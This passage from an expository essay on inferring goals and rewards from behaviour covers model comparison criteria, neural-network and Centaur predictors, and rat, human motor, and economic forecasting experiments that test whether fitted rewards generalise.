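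To get a single answer, Wang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which they calculate from the transition dynamics. In the exact version of this calculation, two actions that lead to the same places have the same features, so they must also have the same reward. The nine simulated tasks fit this assumption, but a rat that enjoys turning right for its own sake does not. Suppose such a rat turns right on 73 percent of runs from each side of the maze, and the state is just its position. Its right turns lead to the food arm from one side and to the empty arm from the other, so the method would assign both arms the same reward, and the rat would appear indifferent.

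A researcher can find such errors by simulating agents that break the model's assumptions, as Vidal-Perez and colleagues did with habits. But this only tests the alternatives someone thought to simulate. Wilson and Collins warn that even successful recovery is a best-case scenario, since the mind is probably far more complex than any model of it.

*How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports correlations between true and recovered values of 0.948 for the learning rate and 0.996 for another parameter, and the method identified every model from data simulated with that model. If people learn in one of the ways these models describe, the method should be able to identify which one. The test can't show that people learn in any of these ways, because it uses only simulated choices. Similarly, a program that recovers the value of food to within 0.11 from 400 simulated choices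 will estimate, with the same precision, that food is worth 1 to a real rat that cares only about turning right.

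## Comparing a reward model with models that have no reward

A program that recovers known rewards from simulated rats will also return a reward for a real rat, and that reward will usually fit the rat's behavior. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that a reader can't judge such a fit without knowing how many possible outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those outcomes, and how likely they were beforehand.

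Suppose a researcher claims that a rat likes food, without saying how much. In a maze with two arms and food in one, the claim allows the rat to turn toward the food at any rate above 50 percent. If it does so on 7 of 10 runs, the result fits the claim, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent, so a rat that slightly avoids food could have done the same. If it does so on 292 of 400 runs, the range is 69 to 77 percent, which excludes every rate the claim forbids. Even that result is weak evidence that the rat likes food if the other arm is flooded, because the rat would be expected to avoid that arm anyway.

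Roberts and Pashler knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six examples, including Kepler's work in astronomy. Roberts and Pashler answered in *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* that the three examples from outside psychology, including Kepler's, had clearly ruled out some outcomes, so the data could plausibly have contradicted them. They considered the three psychological examples flawed.

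### The rivals

A reward model can also fail by losing to a model that has no reward in it. Four kinds are worth including:

| Rival | What it predicts at a junction | What it means if the reward model does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Policy table | The turning frequency seen there before | The reward adds nothing to prediction in this maze |
| Repetition model | Probably the same turn as last time | The preference may be a habit |
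| Simple heuristic | For example, follow the right-hand wall | The animal may not need a goal |
| Flexible neural network | Whatever it has learned from earlier choices and outcomes | Little predictable behavior may be left to explain |

The policy table is an imitation model with a separate entry for every junction. Researchers often expect the network, unlike the other three models, to win the comparison, and they include it to measure the margin.

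### Paying for flexibility

Researchers usually score a model by its log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the animal's choices. A model that assigns equal probability to two options scores −0.69 nats per choice. Flexible models tend to score higher on the data used to fit them, so a fair comparison has to correct for flexibility.

The most direct correction is to score the models on held-out data. In tenfold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into ten parts, fits each model to nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. Holding out whole sessions is a harder test than holding out scattered choices, because an animal's mood or hunger may affect all its choices on one day.

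The marginal likelihood corrects for flexibility without setting any data aside. It averages the likelihood over all the parameter values the model allows, weighted by how probable they were beforehand:

P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | θ, model) P(θ | model) dθ

Suppose a researcher has fixed the value of food at 1 in advance, so the food model predicts that a rat will turn right on 73 percent of runs. The rat then turns right on 7 runs out of 10. The food model gives this sequence of choices a probability of 0.0022. A policy table can match the observed 70 percent exactly, so its best fit is slightly better. But if every turning frequency is equally likely beforehand, the average probability the table gives the sequence is 7! × 3!/11! = 0.00076, because most of the frequencies it allows fit badly. The odds are 2.9 to 1 in favor of the food model. If the rat had turned right only twice, they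 would be about 140 to 1 in favor of the table.

This average is often hard to compute, so many researchers use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a large-sample approximation to −2 times its logarithm:

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood at the best fit. Lower is better. Each parameter therefore costs ½ log n nats of log-likelihood.

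### A goal against a table

In an invented experiment, a researcher puts a mouse at each of 20 two-way junctions 50 times and records which way it turns, 1,000 choices in all. The goal model has two parameters, the place the mouse is heading for and the probability that it turns toward that place. The policy table has 20 parameters, one for each junction. With 1,000 choices, the penalty is 3.45 nats per parameter, so the table has to fit better by more than 18 × 3.45 = 62 nats to be preferred.

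Ng and Russell's idea that a reward is a shorter description of behavior than a policy can fail this test. If the goal model is true, the table will still fit nine or ten nats better by chance, which is far too little. But suppose the mouse turns toward the goal on 63 percent of runs at half of the junctions and on 83 percent at the others. The goal model, with its single probability of 73 percent, is then wrong, and on average the table fits about 35 nats better. Which model wins depends on the criterion. The table below includes the Akaike information criterion (AIC), under which each parameter costs one nat whatever the amount of data:

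| Criterion | Extra fit the policy table needs | Preferred model if it fits 35 nats better |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 18 nats | Policy table |
| Marginal likelihood | About 31 nats | Policy table, narrowly |
| BIC | 62 nats | Goal model |

The marginal likelihood figure assumes that all turning frequencies were equally likely beforehand and that the goal could have been in any of 20 places. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood but penalizes the table much more heavily here, because it counts all 1,000 choices as evidence about every parameter, whereas each entry in the table depends on only 50. Held-out data would favor the table, as AIC does, by about 16 nats over another 1,000 choices. Choosing among these scores after seeing them all gives a researcher another free parameter, because the choice can affect which model is preferred.

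The mouse could have a goal even if the reward model does worse than the table. A soft-optimal mouse makes fewer mistakes where more is at stake, so a model with a goal and a temperature might predict both 63 and 83 percent, still with two parameters.

A reward table with one free number per junction has the same 20 parameters as the policy table and can reproduce any frequencies that the policy table can. The two therefore get the same BIC score whatever the mouse does. A reward can score better for simplicity only if it has fewer parameters than the policy table.

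### How much there is to predict

Beating the rivals doesn't tell us how much a reward model leaves out. An accuracy of 55 percent would be strikingly good for predicting whether a stock will rise and very bad for predicting the motion of a planet, as Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out. They define completeness as the share of the achievable improvement over a naive rule that a model achieves:

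completeness = (error of the naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

In the mouse example, the naive rule is a coin toss and the error is the average negative log-likelihood. The coin toss has an error of 0.693 nats per choice, the goal model 0.583, and a model that uses the true frequencies 0.557. The goal model therefore achieves 0.110 of the possible 0.136 reduction in error, so its completeness is 81 percent. If the error is instead the share of wrong guesses, its completeness is 100 percent, because the turn toward the goal is the best guess at every junction and no model can be right more than 73 percent of the time.

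Nobody knows the true frequencies for real animals. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the ceiling with a lookup table that learns the best prediction for each situation separately, and they check the table on held-out data. Prospect theory's 95 percent for gambles was a completeness score. Of the models they tested of how people try to imitate random sequences, the best is only 24 percent complete by the same measure.

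A lookup table needs many observations of each situation. A mouse that runs freely through a maze has a different history each time and may never be in the same situation twice. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the usual alternative, which is to train a flexible predictor such as a neural network and treat its error as the lowest achievable. Researchers who did this found that economic models were nearly as accurate as the flexible predictor for several laboratory behaviors, including how people value gambles and how often they cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

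If the network falls short of the true ceiling, the economic model will look more complete than it is. Liang suggests training the network on different amounts of data to see whether it is still improving. The ceiling also depends on the network's inputs. A reward model may be 95 percent complete relative to a network that is given only the mouse's position, and much less complete relative to one that is also given the time since the mouse last ate.

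High completeness is stronger evidence for a model that is also restrictive, because a policy table and an unrestricted reward both reach 100 percent with enough data.

### Small networks against learning models

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) compared flexible predictors with reinforcement learning models on eight datasets from animals and people. In a typical task, a monkey chose between two options, one that gave a reward 70 percent of the time and one that gave it 30 percent of the time, and these rates swapped without warning. Most of the classical models of this task were variants of the standard learning model, which updates an option's value after each reward.

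A recurrent network also carries a few numbers, called units, from one trial to the next, but it learns from the data how to update them. This takes many more parameters. The smallest networks, with one or two units, had 40 to 80, while the classical models had 2 to 10. Ji-An and colleagues therefore compared all the models on held-out trials. For the animals, they held out whole blocks of about 150 trials.

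| Task | Subjects | Networks that predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Two options whose payoffs swap | 2 monkeys | Two units |
| Two-stage choice | 4 rats | Two units, not significantly worse than the best |
| Two-stage choice in which actions also change where they lead | 17 mice | Four units |
| Three tasks for people | 918 to 1,961 people in each | 5 to 20 units |

In the animal tasks, every network predicted choices better than all the classical models that tracked the same number of changing quantities. Some of the more than 30 classical models included a habit of repeating choices, so the lack of such a habit doesn't fully explain the networks' advantage. The networks also predicted choices better than a model that made ideal use of the evidence, which suggests that the animals didn't use it ideally. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvements were small.

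The networks predicted better than the classical models only after training on 500 to 3,000 trials per animal. For one mouse, Ji-An and colleagues reduced the number needed from 3,000 to 350 by training a large network on many mice and then training a small one to copy its predictions for that mouse. With only 300 choices from one animal, a reward model can therefore easily beat a network trained on those choices alone, but this doesn't show that the reward model has captured everything predictable in them.

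The experimenters set the rewards in these tasks, so nobody had to infer what the animals were working for. The networks' success counts against particular rules for learning from rewards, not against the assumption that the animals wanted the rewards. In one monkey's network, when an option went unrewarded, its value drifted toward the value of the other option, whereas classical models with forgetting let values fade toward zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a classical model, it outperformed the versions with ordinary forgetting and nearly matched the two-unit network.

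Ji-An and colleagues rejected AIC and BIC for this comparison partly because many parameter settings in a neural network can produce the same predictions, so the number of parameters overstates the network's flexibility. Reward tables have the same problem because of potential-based shaping. For the maze of a hundred squares, a researcher who uses BIC should count 300 parameters, not 400.

### Centaur and the question of explanation

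Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took prediction without a stated theory much further in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. About 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices in these experiments.

Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialized psychological models did in all but one of the experiments they compared. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, against 0.56 for the psychological models. This means that Centaur assigned a probability of roughly 64 percent to the response people actually made, while the psychological models assigned roughly 57 percent. The comparison somewhat favored Centaur, because it received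 each person's whole history of choices and could adapt its predictions to that person. Each psychological model was fitted with one set of parameters for everyone, so it couldn't allow for one person learning faster than another.

This matters for anyone who hopes to explain behavior by a reward, because Centaur does not specify what people want, what they believe or how they decide. A critic can argue that replacing one system nobody understands with another explains nothing. Centaur also has so many parameters that it's hard to tell what behavior it rules out, which was Roberts and Pashler's complaint about good fits. It does rule out some behavior, as shown by a study in which people predicted either human moves or an artificial agent's moves in economic games. Like the people, Centaur did well on the human moves (64 percent correct) and badly on the artificial ones (35 percent).

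Binz and colleagues write that the next step should be to translate Centaur into a finished theory, and they give an example of how it could help. In an earlier experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated as good or bad. Binz and colleagues gave the transcripts to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which suggested that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but worse than Centaur (AIC 181.7 versus 72.5, where lower is better).

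Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings when a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies, counting ratings and trusting the best expert. This lowered the AIC to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. They concluded that people combine simple heuristics and don't follow the weighted-additive strategy, in which each rating counts in proportion to the expert's reliability.

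Centaur was useful here in the same way as the small networks, because it showed which choices a simple model should have been able to predict. It is less clear that the result settles how people decide. Counting gives the four experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and trusting the best expert gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Averaging the two scores equally gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56, which is also a weighted-additive strategy, but with different weights from the 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the version that lost. Someone who combines the two heuristics this way would make the same choices as someone who weighs the experts by these numbers, so better prediction could not tell them apart.

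### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a single calculation to compare explaining a system's behavior by a goal with explaining it by a mechanism. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished between predicting a thing from physics and predicting it as if it had beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics, since a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanism "start heating when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions.

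Orseau and colleagues simulated an object that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Described as an agent, the object is heading for one of the balloons and takes a best move at each step, apart from random errors. Described as a device, it reacts only to the type of square in front of it and its own last move. There are 6 types of square and 4 possible last moves, which makes 24 contexts. They give the two descriptions equal probability at the start, so that

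P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the marginal likelihood of the path under that description. Both have exact formulas. For an agent with a known goal, if exactly one move is best at each step and m of the T moves are mistakes, the formula is

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, m) × 3^m]

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to place m mistakes among T moves. To get M_agent, we average this over the four goals. For a device, each context contributes

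3! × (n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄!) / (n + 3)!

where n₁ to n₄ count how often the object made each move in that context, and n is their total. M_device is the product over all contexts.

Suppose an object takes 20 steps to a balloon without a mistake. If that balloon is the goal, the formula gives the path a probability of 1/21. Since the goal could have been any of four, the agent description gives the path a probability of at least 1/84. If the object was in five contexts four times each, and always made the same move in a given context, each context contributes a factor of 1/35. The device description then gives the path a probability of about 1 in 53 million, so the odds are about 600,000 to 1 in favor of an agent. The device description gives a lower probability because the device's reaction in each context must be estimated separately from the data, whereas one goal predicts every move.

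The table shows the negative log-likelihoods that Orseau and colleagues report for six paths. The description with the lower number is the better one.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
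| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The object that took a detour still counts as an agent, by odds of about 100,000 to 1, because the device description fitted even worse than the agent description. The object that changed its goal counts as an agent only if the model allows goals to change. When the model did not allow this, the agent description scored 92.1 and the device description scored better.

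The method assigned a 92 percent probability to the random path being a device. But a model in which all four moves are always equally likely would have scored 138.6, better than either description. The odds compare only the models a researcher has included, so a reward model may come out ahead even when both models are poor.

The lists of goals and reactions matter just as much. The only goals on the list were the four balloons, so the wall-following object could not be described as wanting to stay near walls, though that would be a natural description. If Orseau and colleagues had included a goal for every possible behavior, the agent description could have matched any device. They discuss this danger, noting that the agent description has the ability to plan built in without any penalty, so if any device can be redescribed as an agent, everything may look like one. They suggest compensating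 by giving goals with long descriptions a much lower prior probability.

The opposite problem arises if the device can be any computer program, however long it takes to run. One such program contains a planner and a goal, so it can do whatever the agent does. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planner to the description, however long the researcher watches. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity relied on the same fact.

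### Rewards that tie

Held-out likelihood, BIC and Bayesian odds can all favor a goal over a mechanism, but they can't distinguish the food reward from the right-turn reward at the rat's original junction. If the rat turns right on 73 percent of runs, each reward will score about −582 nats on 1,000 held-out runs, 111 nats better than a coin toss. Both models would also have one parameter and the same BIC if the researcher had fitted each reward's value. If the food reward beats a coin toss, a habit and a neural network, so does the right-turn reward. The experiment doesn't change the Bayesian odds between the two rewards, so any preference for food comes from the researcher's prior.

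## Experiments that changed the environment

Psychologists were trying to distinguish between food and right turns as explanations of behavior long before anyone wrote a program to infer rewards. In the 1940s, they disagreed about what a rat learns when it finds food in a maze. Edward Tolman thought it learns where the food is, while followers of Clark Hull thought it learns a habit of making a particular turn when it sees the junction. A rat that learns as Tolman thought behaves as if food is worth 1, and a rat that learns as Hull's followers thought behaves as if turning right is worth 1.

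### Rats in the plus maze

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) built a plus-shaped maze. As *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021) describes, they started rats from two opposite arms and hid food in one of the other two. In one task the food stayed in the same arm, so the rats had to turn right from one start and left from the other. In the other task the food switched arms whenever the start did, so the same turn always led to it. The rats learned the first task much faster, and Tolman and colleagues concluded that rats find it simpler to head for a place than to repeat a turn.

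This result shows which task is easier to learn, but not what a rat is doing when both explanations fit its behavior. To find that out, the experimenter has to train the rat from a single start and then change something. Blodgett and McCutchan did this in 1948, using plain surroundings with one reflective disc as a landmark. After training, they moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. Most of the rats ignored it and made their usual turn. Even a rat that followed the disc might only have had a habit of running toward discs, so later experimenters put many objects around the maze and moved the rat instead.

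Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, trained rats for 14 days, with four runs a day, always from the same start and with food in the same arm. On Day 8 and Day 16, they started each rat once from the opposite side. Shortly before these tests, they injected salt water or lidocaine, an anesthetic that briefly switches off the part of the brain it reaches.

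| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Went to the food's place | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the food's place | Went to the food's place |

A researcher who had inferred a reward for food during the first week would have predicted the rats' behavior correctly for Day 8 and incorrectly for Day 16. The bottom row shows that rats with an inactive caudate nucleus still went to the correct place on Day 16, which rules out the usual excuse for the wrong prediction, that the rats no longer knew where the food was. The other rats presumably knew the place too but didn't use that knowledge. They may have valued food as much as ever and turned right out of habit, which is a change in the planner, rather than because they had come to enjoy turning right.

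The shift doesn't always happen. Cahill, Vousden and colleagues (2018), in *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum Does Not Enduringly Disrupt*, tested 12 rats with an adapted version of the same procedure. They found equal numbers of place learners and turn repeaters on both Day 8 and Day 16, although 8 of the 12 rats had switched groups in between. If every rat had chosen at random in both tests, at least 8 would have switched about one time in five, so a single test run may be weak evidence about an individual rat. In another group of 16 rats, a large majority still went to the food's place after 21 days of training.

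*Place vs. Response Learning* describes many other conditions that affect the result. Rats are more likely to go to the place where they found food when there is plenty to see around the maze, and more likely to repeat the turn after stress, such as the smell of a predator. In some studies, only males shifted toward habit with training. The psychologist Frank Restle reviewed the early experiments in 1957 and concluded that rats are not by nature either place learners or response learners, and that more experiments to settle the question would be fruitless.

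Some of these conditions are stronger evidence than others against a reward for food. In a bare room, a rat may not notice that it has started from the opposite side. This explanation is less plausible for the repeated turns after long training in a room full of landmarks.

### Changing what the food is worth

Moving the rat changes the transition dynamics. An experimenter can also keep the dynamics the same and change the reward by making the animal dislike the food it has been working for. If the animal acts to get that food, it should stop working at once, without learning from new failures.

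Anthony Dickinson and Christopher Adams tested this prediction in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and received another kind for free. The researchers then paired one of the two foods with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats avoided it. For some rats this was the earned food, and for others it was the free food. The rats could then press the lever again, but no food came out, so they couldn't learn by trial and error that pressing led to a food they now avoided. The rats that had learned to avoid the earned food pressed less than the others.

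Both groups had been ill and had lost a food they liked, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. The result is also evidence against the idea that the rats pressed purely out of habit or found pressing itself rewarding, since in either case they should have pressed as much as before.

The size of the drop in pressing also shows how much of the pressing depended on the food. In an invented example, a rat presses in 88 percent of short intervals, which is a log odds of 2. If 1.5 of this comes from the value of the food and 0.5 from habit, the rat will press in 62 percent of intervals once the food has lost its value. If 0.5 comes from the value of the food and 1.5 from habit, it will still press in 82 percent.

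Adams repeated the experiment in 1982 with different amounts of training. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after the change, but rats that had earned it with 500 didn't. Researchers have had trouble producing the same effect in people. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to a change in what their actions earned.

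### Muscles that keep their habits

Researchers who study movement usually infer a cost, such as effort, instead of a reward. Several muscles move the wrist, and many different combinations of them can produce the same force. People appear to choose the combination that keeps effort or variability low, so a model that minimizes such a cost fits ordinary movements well.

de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012), in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, tested whether people would go on minimizing the cost when their muscles changed. They recorded the electrical activity of people's wrist muscles and used a computer to calculate in real time the force these muscles would produce. This allowed them to simulate paralysis by leaving one muscle out of the calculation.

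A simplified version with two muscles shows what the cost predicts. Suppose one unit of activity produces 2 units of force in muscle A and 1 unit in muscle B, both pulling in the same direction. The person needs 5 units of force and wants to minimize a² + b², where a and b are the activity of the two muscles. Now the computer starts ignoring muscle B:

| | Muscle A | Muscle B | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
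| Best pattern before the change | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Best pattern after the change | 2.5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Old pattern, scaled up until the force is right | 2.5 | 1.25 | 7.81 |

The two explanations agreed perfectly before the change. After it, someone who minimizes effort should relax muscle B, while someone with a fixed pattern should use it more than before.

de Rugy and colleagues found that people increased the activity of all their muscles, including ones that no longer helped. When the researchers made the simulated force of one muscle unusually noisy, people continued to use that muscle too. Real changes to the mechanics of the wrist didn't alter the pattern either. The results rule out a brain that quickly works out the best pattern for whatever muscles it has. They don't rule out that effort shaped the pattern in the first place, over years of practice with normal muscles. *Learning us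 muscles* (2021) proposes something like this. It argues that people learn programs for moving by trial and error, remember them and adjust between them, and that these programs only have to be good enough.

### Walkers who found a cheaper step

Jessica Selinger and colleagues (2015) got a more favorable result for energy use. At a given speed, people tend to walk at the step rate that uses the least energy. The researchers fitted people with robotic braces that resisted knee movement by an amount that depended on their step rate. This moved the step rate that used the least energy below the usual one for some people and above it for others.

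Suppose, for example, changing the step rate by x percent raises energy use by 0.1x² percent, and the device adds another x percent. The total change is 0.1x² + x, which is lowest at x = −5. Someone who steps 5 percent more slowly then uses 2.5 percent less energy than someone who keeps the old rate. A walker who just likes the usual rhythm would stay at x = 0, and an imitation model would predict the same.

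The walkers moved to the new lowest-energy step rate within minutes, even though it saved them less than 5 percent of their energy. When the researchers pushed them away from it, they returned within seconds. The lowest-energy rate went up for some people and down for others, so we can't explain the change by saying that heavy braces make people walk slowly. The researchers also measured how much energy each step rate required, so they didn't have to infer it from the steps they wanted to explain.

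However, most walkers didn't find the step rate that used less energy by themselves. Selinger and colleagues reported in 2019 that people whose steps naturally varied a lot could start adapting spontaneously, while others first needed to experience a way of walking that used less energy. The energy savings may have been too small to notice. Simha and colleagues (2021) tested this by pulling walkers forward or backward at the waist with a force that depended on their step rate. In three stages, they increased the energy saved by a given change in step rate. Nobody adapted spontaneously at any stage. After the same people had followed a metronome to a rate that used less energy, they moved toward it on their own.

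A walker who keeps the old rhythm may still care about energy. The researcher can check by leading the walker through other step rates and then letting them choose. A similar explanation might apply to de Rugy and colleagues' result if people never tried the pattern with one muscle relaxed.

The assumption that people minimize energy may also be wrong. Energy use usually rises with the strain on individual muscles, so we can't tell from ordinary walking which one people are trying to reduce. McDonald and colleagues (2022) gave 10 people a choice between two ways of walking, one of which used less energy overall but put more strain on certain muscles. The participants chose the one that put less strain on those muscles. A model that minimizes energy could have predicted ordinary walking correctly in many tests and still been wrong about this choice.

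### A train line and a school subsidy

Economists have checked some forecasts like the one about Danish car taxes against what people later did. One forecast, from the early 1970s, was about BART, a new rapid transit system in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Before BART was available, Daniel McFadden and colleagues asked 771 commuters how they traveled to work. They estimated how much weight each person gave to the price, the time on board, the walk and other features of each way of traveling. BART had no past riders, but they could use the same weights to calculate its value from its price and timetable.

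The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each dollar lowers the value of a trip by 0.5, each minute on board by 0.03 and each minute of walking by 0.08. The shares follow the soft-optimal rule at a temperature of 1.

| | Price | On board | Walk | Value | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | $3 | 25 min | 0 min | −2.25 | 63% | 48% |
| Bus | $1 | 50 min | 10 min | −2.80 | 37% | 28% |
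| Train | $2 | 25 min | 15 min | −2.95 | – | 24% |

A policy table could not predict the train's share, because it has no entry for the train. The calculation rests on some strong assumptions. One is that the train takes riders from cars and buses in proportion to their earlier shares, although it may well take more from buses. Another is that a minute of walking to a train is as unpleasant as a minute of walking to a bus. If the walk to the train is twice as unpleasant, the train's predicted share falls from 24 to 9 percent.

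Before BART opened, McFadden's group predicted that it would carry 6.3 percent of commuters. The official forecast was 15 percent, and the actual share was 6.2 percent. McFadden later acknowledged that the close match was partly luck, given the margin of error, but the official forecast shows that the outcome was not obvious in advance.

The total hides a large error in the forecast for people walking to BART. When the researchers treated walking to BART as a separate option, their model predicted that twelve times as many people would choose it as actually did. They traced most of the error to the neighborhoods around the stations, where the walk was a different experience from the walk to a bus stop. Unlike the weights for time and money, the weight for walking didn't carry over to the new system.

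Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) compared their predictions with the results of a randomized experiment. Mexico's Progresa program paid poor families whose children went to school. The government introduced it in 320 randomly chosen villages and delayed it in 186 others. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children without using data from families already receiving the subsidy.

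They could predict its effect because children's wages varied. Suppose a family has an income of 500 without the child's wages, and the child could earn 100 by working. Without a subsidy, the family has 500 if the child goes to school and 600 if the child works. With a subsidy of 40 for attending school, it has 540 or 600. A family with an income of 540 whose child could earn 60 has the same two options without a subsidy. A researcher who knows what families like the second do can therefore predict how the first will respond to the subsidy, provided the family cares only about its total income, not the source.

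The predicted effects on schooling were close to the effects in the experiment. This counts against the idea that parents keep sending their children to school or to work out of custom, whatever it costs them. It also supports the assumption that parents treat a subsidy for schooling much like a lower wage for their child. That assumption could easily have been wrong, because the program paid the money to mothers and told families what it was for, and either could have made the subsidy matter more than wages did. Todd and Wolpin made their prediction after the experiment was over, so readers have to trust that its results didn't influence how they built the model. They also proposed a different payment schedule that their model predicts would raise schooling more at a similar cost, but the experiment didn't test it.

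### Carrying a fitted model to other people and other gambles

A single forecast may succeed by luck, so it is useful to have a measure that covers many of them. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, define the transfer error of a model as its error on data from a new domain, such as a new group of people, when its parameters come from an old one. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they also divide this by the lowest error that any of the models achieves when fitted to the new group itself:

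normalized transfer error = (error on the new group, with parameters from the old group) / (lowest error of any model fitted to the new group)

A value of 1 means the researcher lost nothing by using old parameters. A third measure, transfer deterioration, divides by the same model's error after refitting, which shows how much that model would gain from new data.

Andrews and colleagues collected data from 44 groups of people in 14 papers. The people had stated the sure amount they considered as good as a gamble with two possible prizes. The researchers compared prospect theory and expected utility theory against two flexible methods. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort gambles into small sets and predicts one amount for each set.

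On held-out data from the same group, both flexible methods predicted better than the two economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. The error of prospect theory was 1.06 times that of the random forest on average. The order changed when they fitted the models to one group and tested them on another:

| Model | Normalized transfer error, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.02 to 2.62 |
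| Random forest | 1.02 to 6.42 |

In a group where the best model has a typical error of $5, the upper ends of the ranges correspond to errors of about $13 and $32. The ranges overlap, so the random forest sometimes does just as well, but its worst errors are much larger.

Andrews and colleagues tested whether the random forest transferred badly because it had learned the peculiarities of one group of people. They used 30 samples from different countries. In 29 of them, people answered questions about the same 27 gambles, and in the other, people answered questions about 23 of those gambles. On these samples, the models' transfer errors were indistinguishable. The models still differed somewhat on the other two measures, but the difference between prospect theory and the random forest was smaller than before.

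So the economic models had an advantage mainly when the gambles changed, not when the people did. Andrews and colleagues give an example. Suppose someone values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit this value perfectly. The same person then values a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $20, and otherwise $10, at $11. The tree still predicts $3 because it was fitted only to the first gamble. Expected utility theory predicts just under $11 because its formula calculates a gamble's value from its prizes and probabilities.

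The details of the failures fit this explanation. In three of the groups, all the gambles had the same two prizes and only the probabilities differed. When the training data came from one of these groups, the random forest's predicted error was 5.5 times that of prospect theory. For all other pairs of groups, it was 1.4 times. Fitting the models to three groups instead of one narrowed the gap between their errors, since the training data then covered a wider range of gambles.

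Prospect theory transfers well even though it rules out little behavior and can fit most random data fairly well. Liang treats restrictiveness (how much behavior a model rules out) and portability (how well it carries over to new settings) as qualities that researchers should measure separately. A flexible formula can transfer well if its predictions change in the right way when the options change.

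### Parameters that don't carry over

Neil Stewart, Emina Canic and Timothy Mullett (2019) are much less optimistic about such formulas. They argue that estimates of how people value money depend on which choices the researcher offered, and so don't generalize to other choices. This happens when the model has the wrong form, because the best-fitting parameters then compensate for the model's errors on those particular choices.

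In an invented example, a person values a prize of z dollars at log(z + 10). An economist who doesn't know this assumes the value is z^a, where a smaller a means more caution. The person considers an even chance of $10 or nothing as good as $4.14 for sure, so the economist estimates that a is 0.79 and predicts that an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $41 to the person. The person's answer is $23, which gives an a of 0.47. The person's preferences are the same and only the prizes have changed, but the economist may report that the person has become more cautious.

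This is consistent with Andrews and colleagues, who showed that economic models usually carry over better than a random forest but still make errors. At the upper end of its range, prospect theory's error is more than twice that of the best fitted model. A researcher may therefore be right to use an old estimate for a forecast even when it isn't a fixed fact about the person.

Maria Eckstein and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem in models of learning. They asked 291 people aged 8 to 30 to do three learning tasks in one session and fitted a reinforcement learning model to each task. People who made noisy choices in one task tended to make them in the others too, but this relationship was weaker than the precision of the estimates would have allowed. The researchers found no evidence that learning rates carried over from one task to another, and in some cases the rates changed with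 age in opposite directions in different tasks.

This rules out treating a learning rate as a trait that one task can measure for all others, but it isn't evidence against the assumption that people wanted the rewards, because the best learning rate depends on the task. If each option either always pays or never pays, and the paying option sometimes changes, a player needs only the last outcome and the best rate is 1. If an option pays 70 percent of the time and this never changes, a player should average over many outcomes by using a low rate. Someone who always tries to earn as much as possible should therefore learn at different rates in the two tasks. A researcher who carries over the learning rate from one task to the other will predict badly, but may predict well by carrying over the goal and working out a new rate.

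### What separates the successes from the failures

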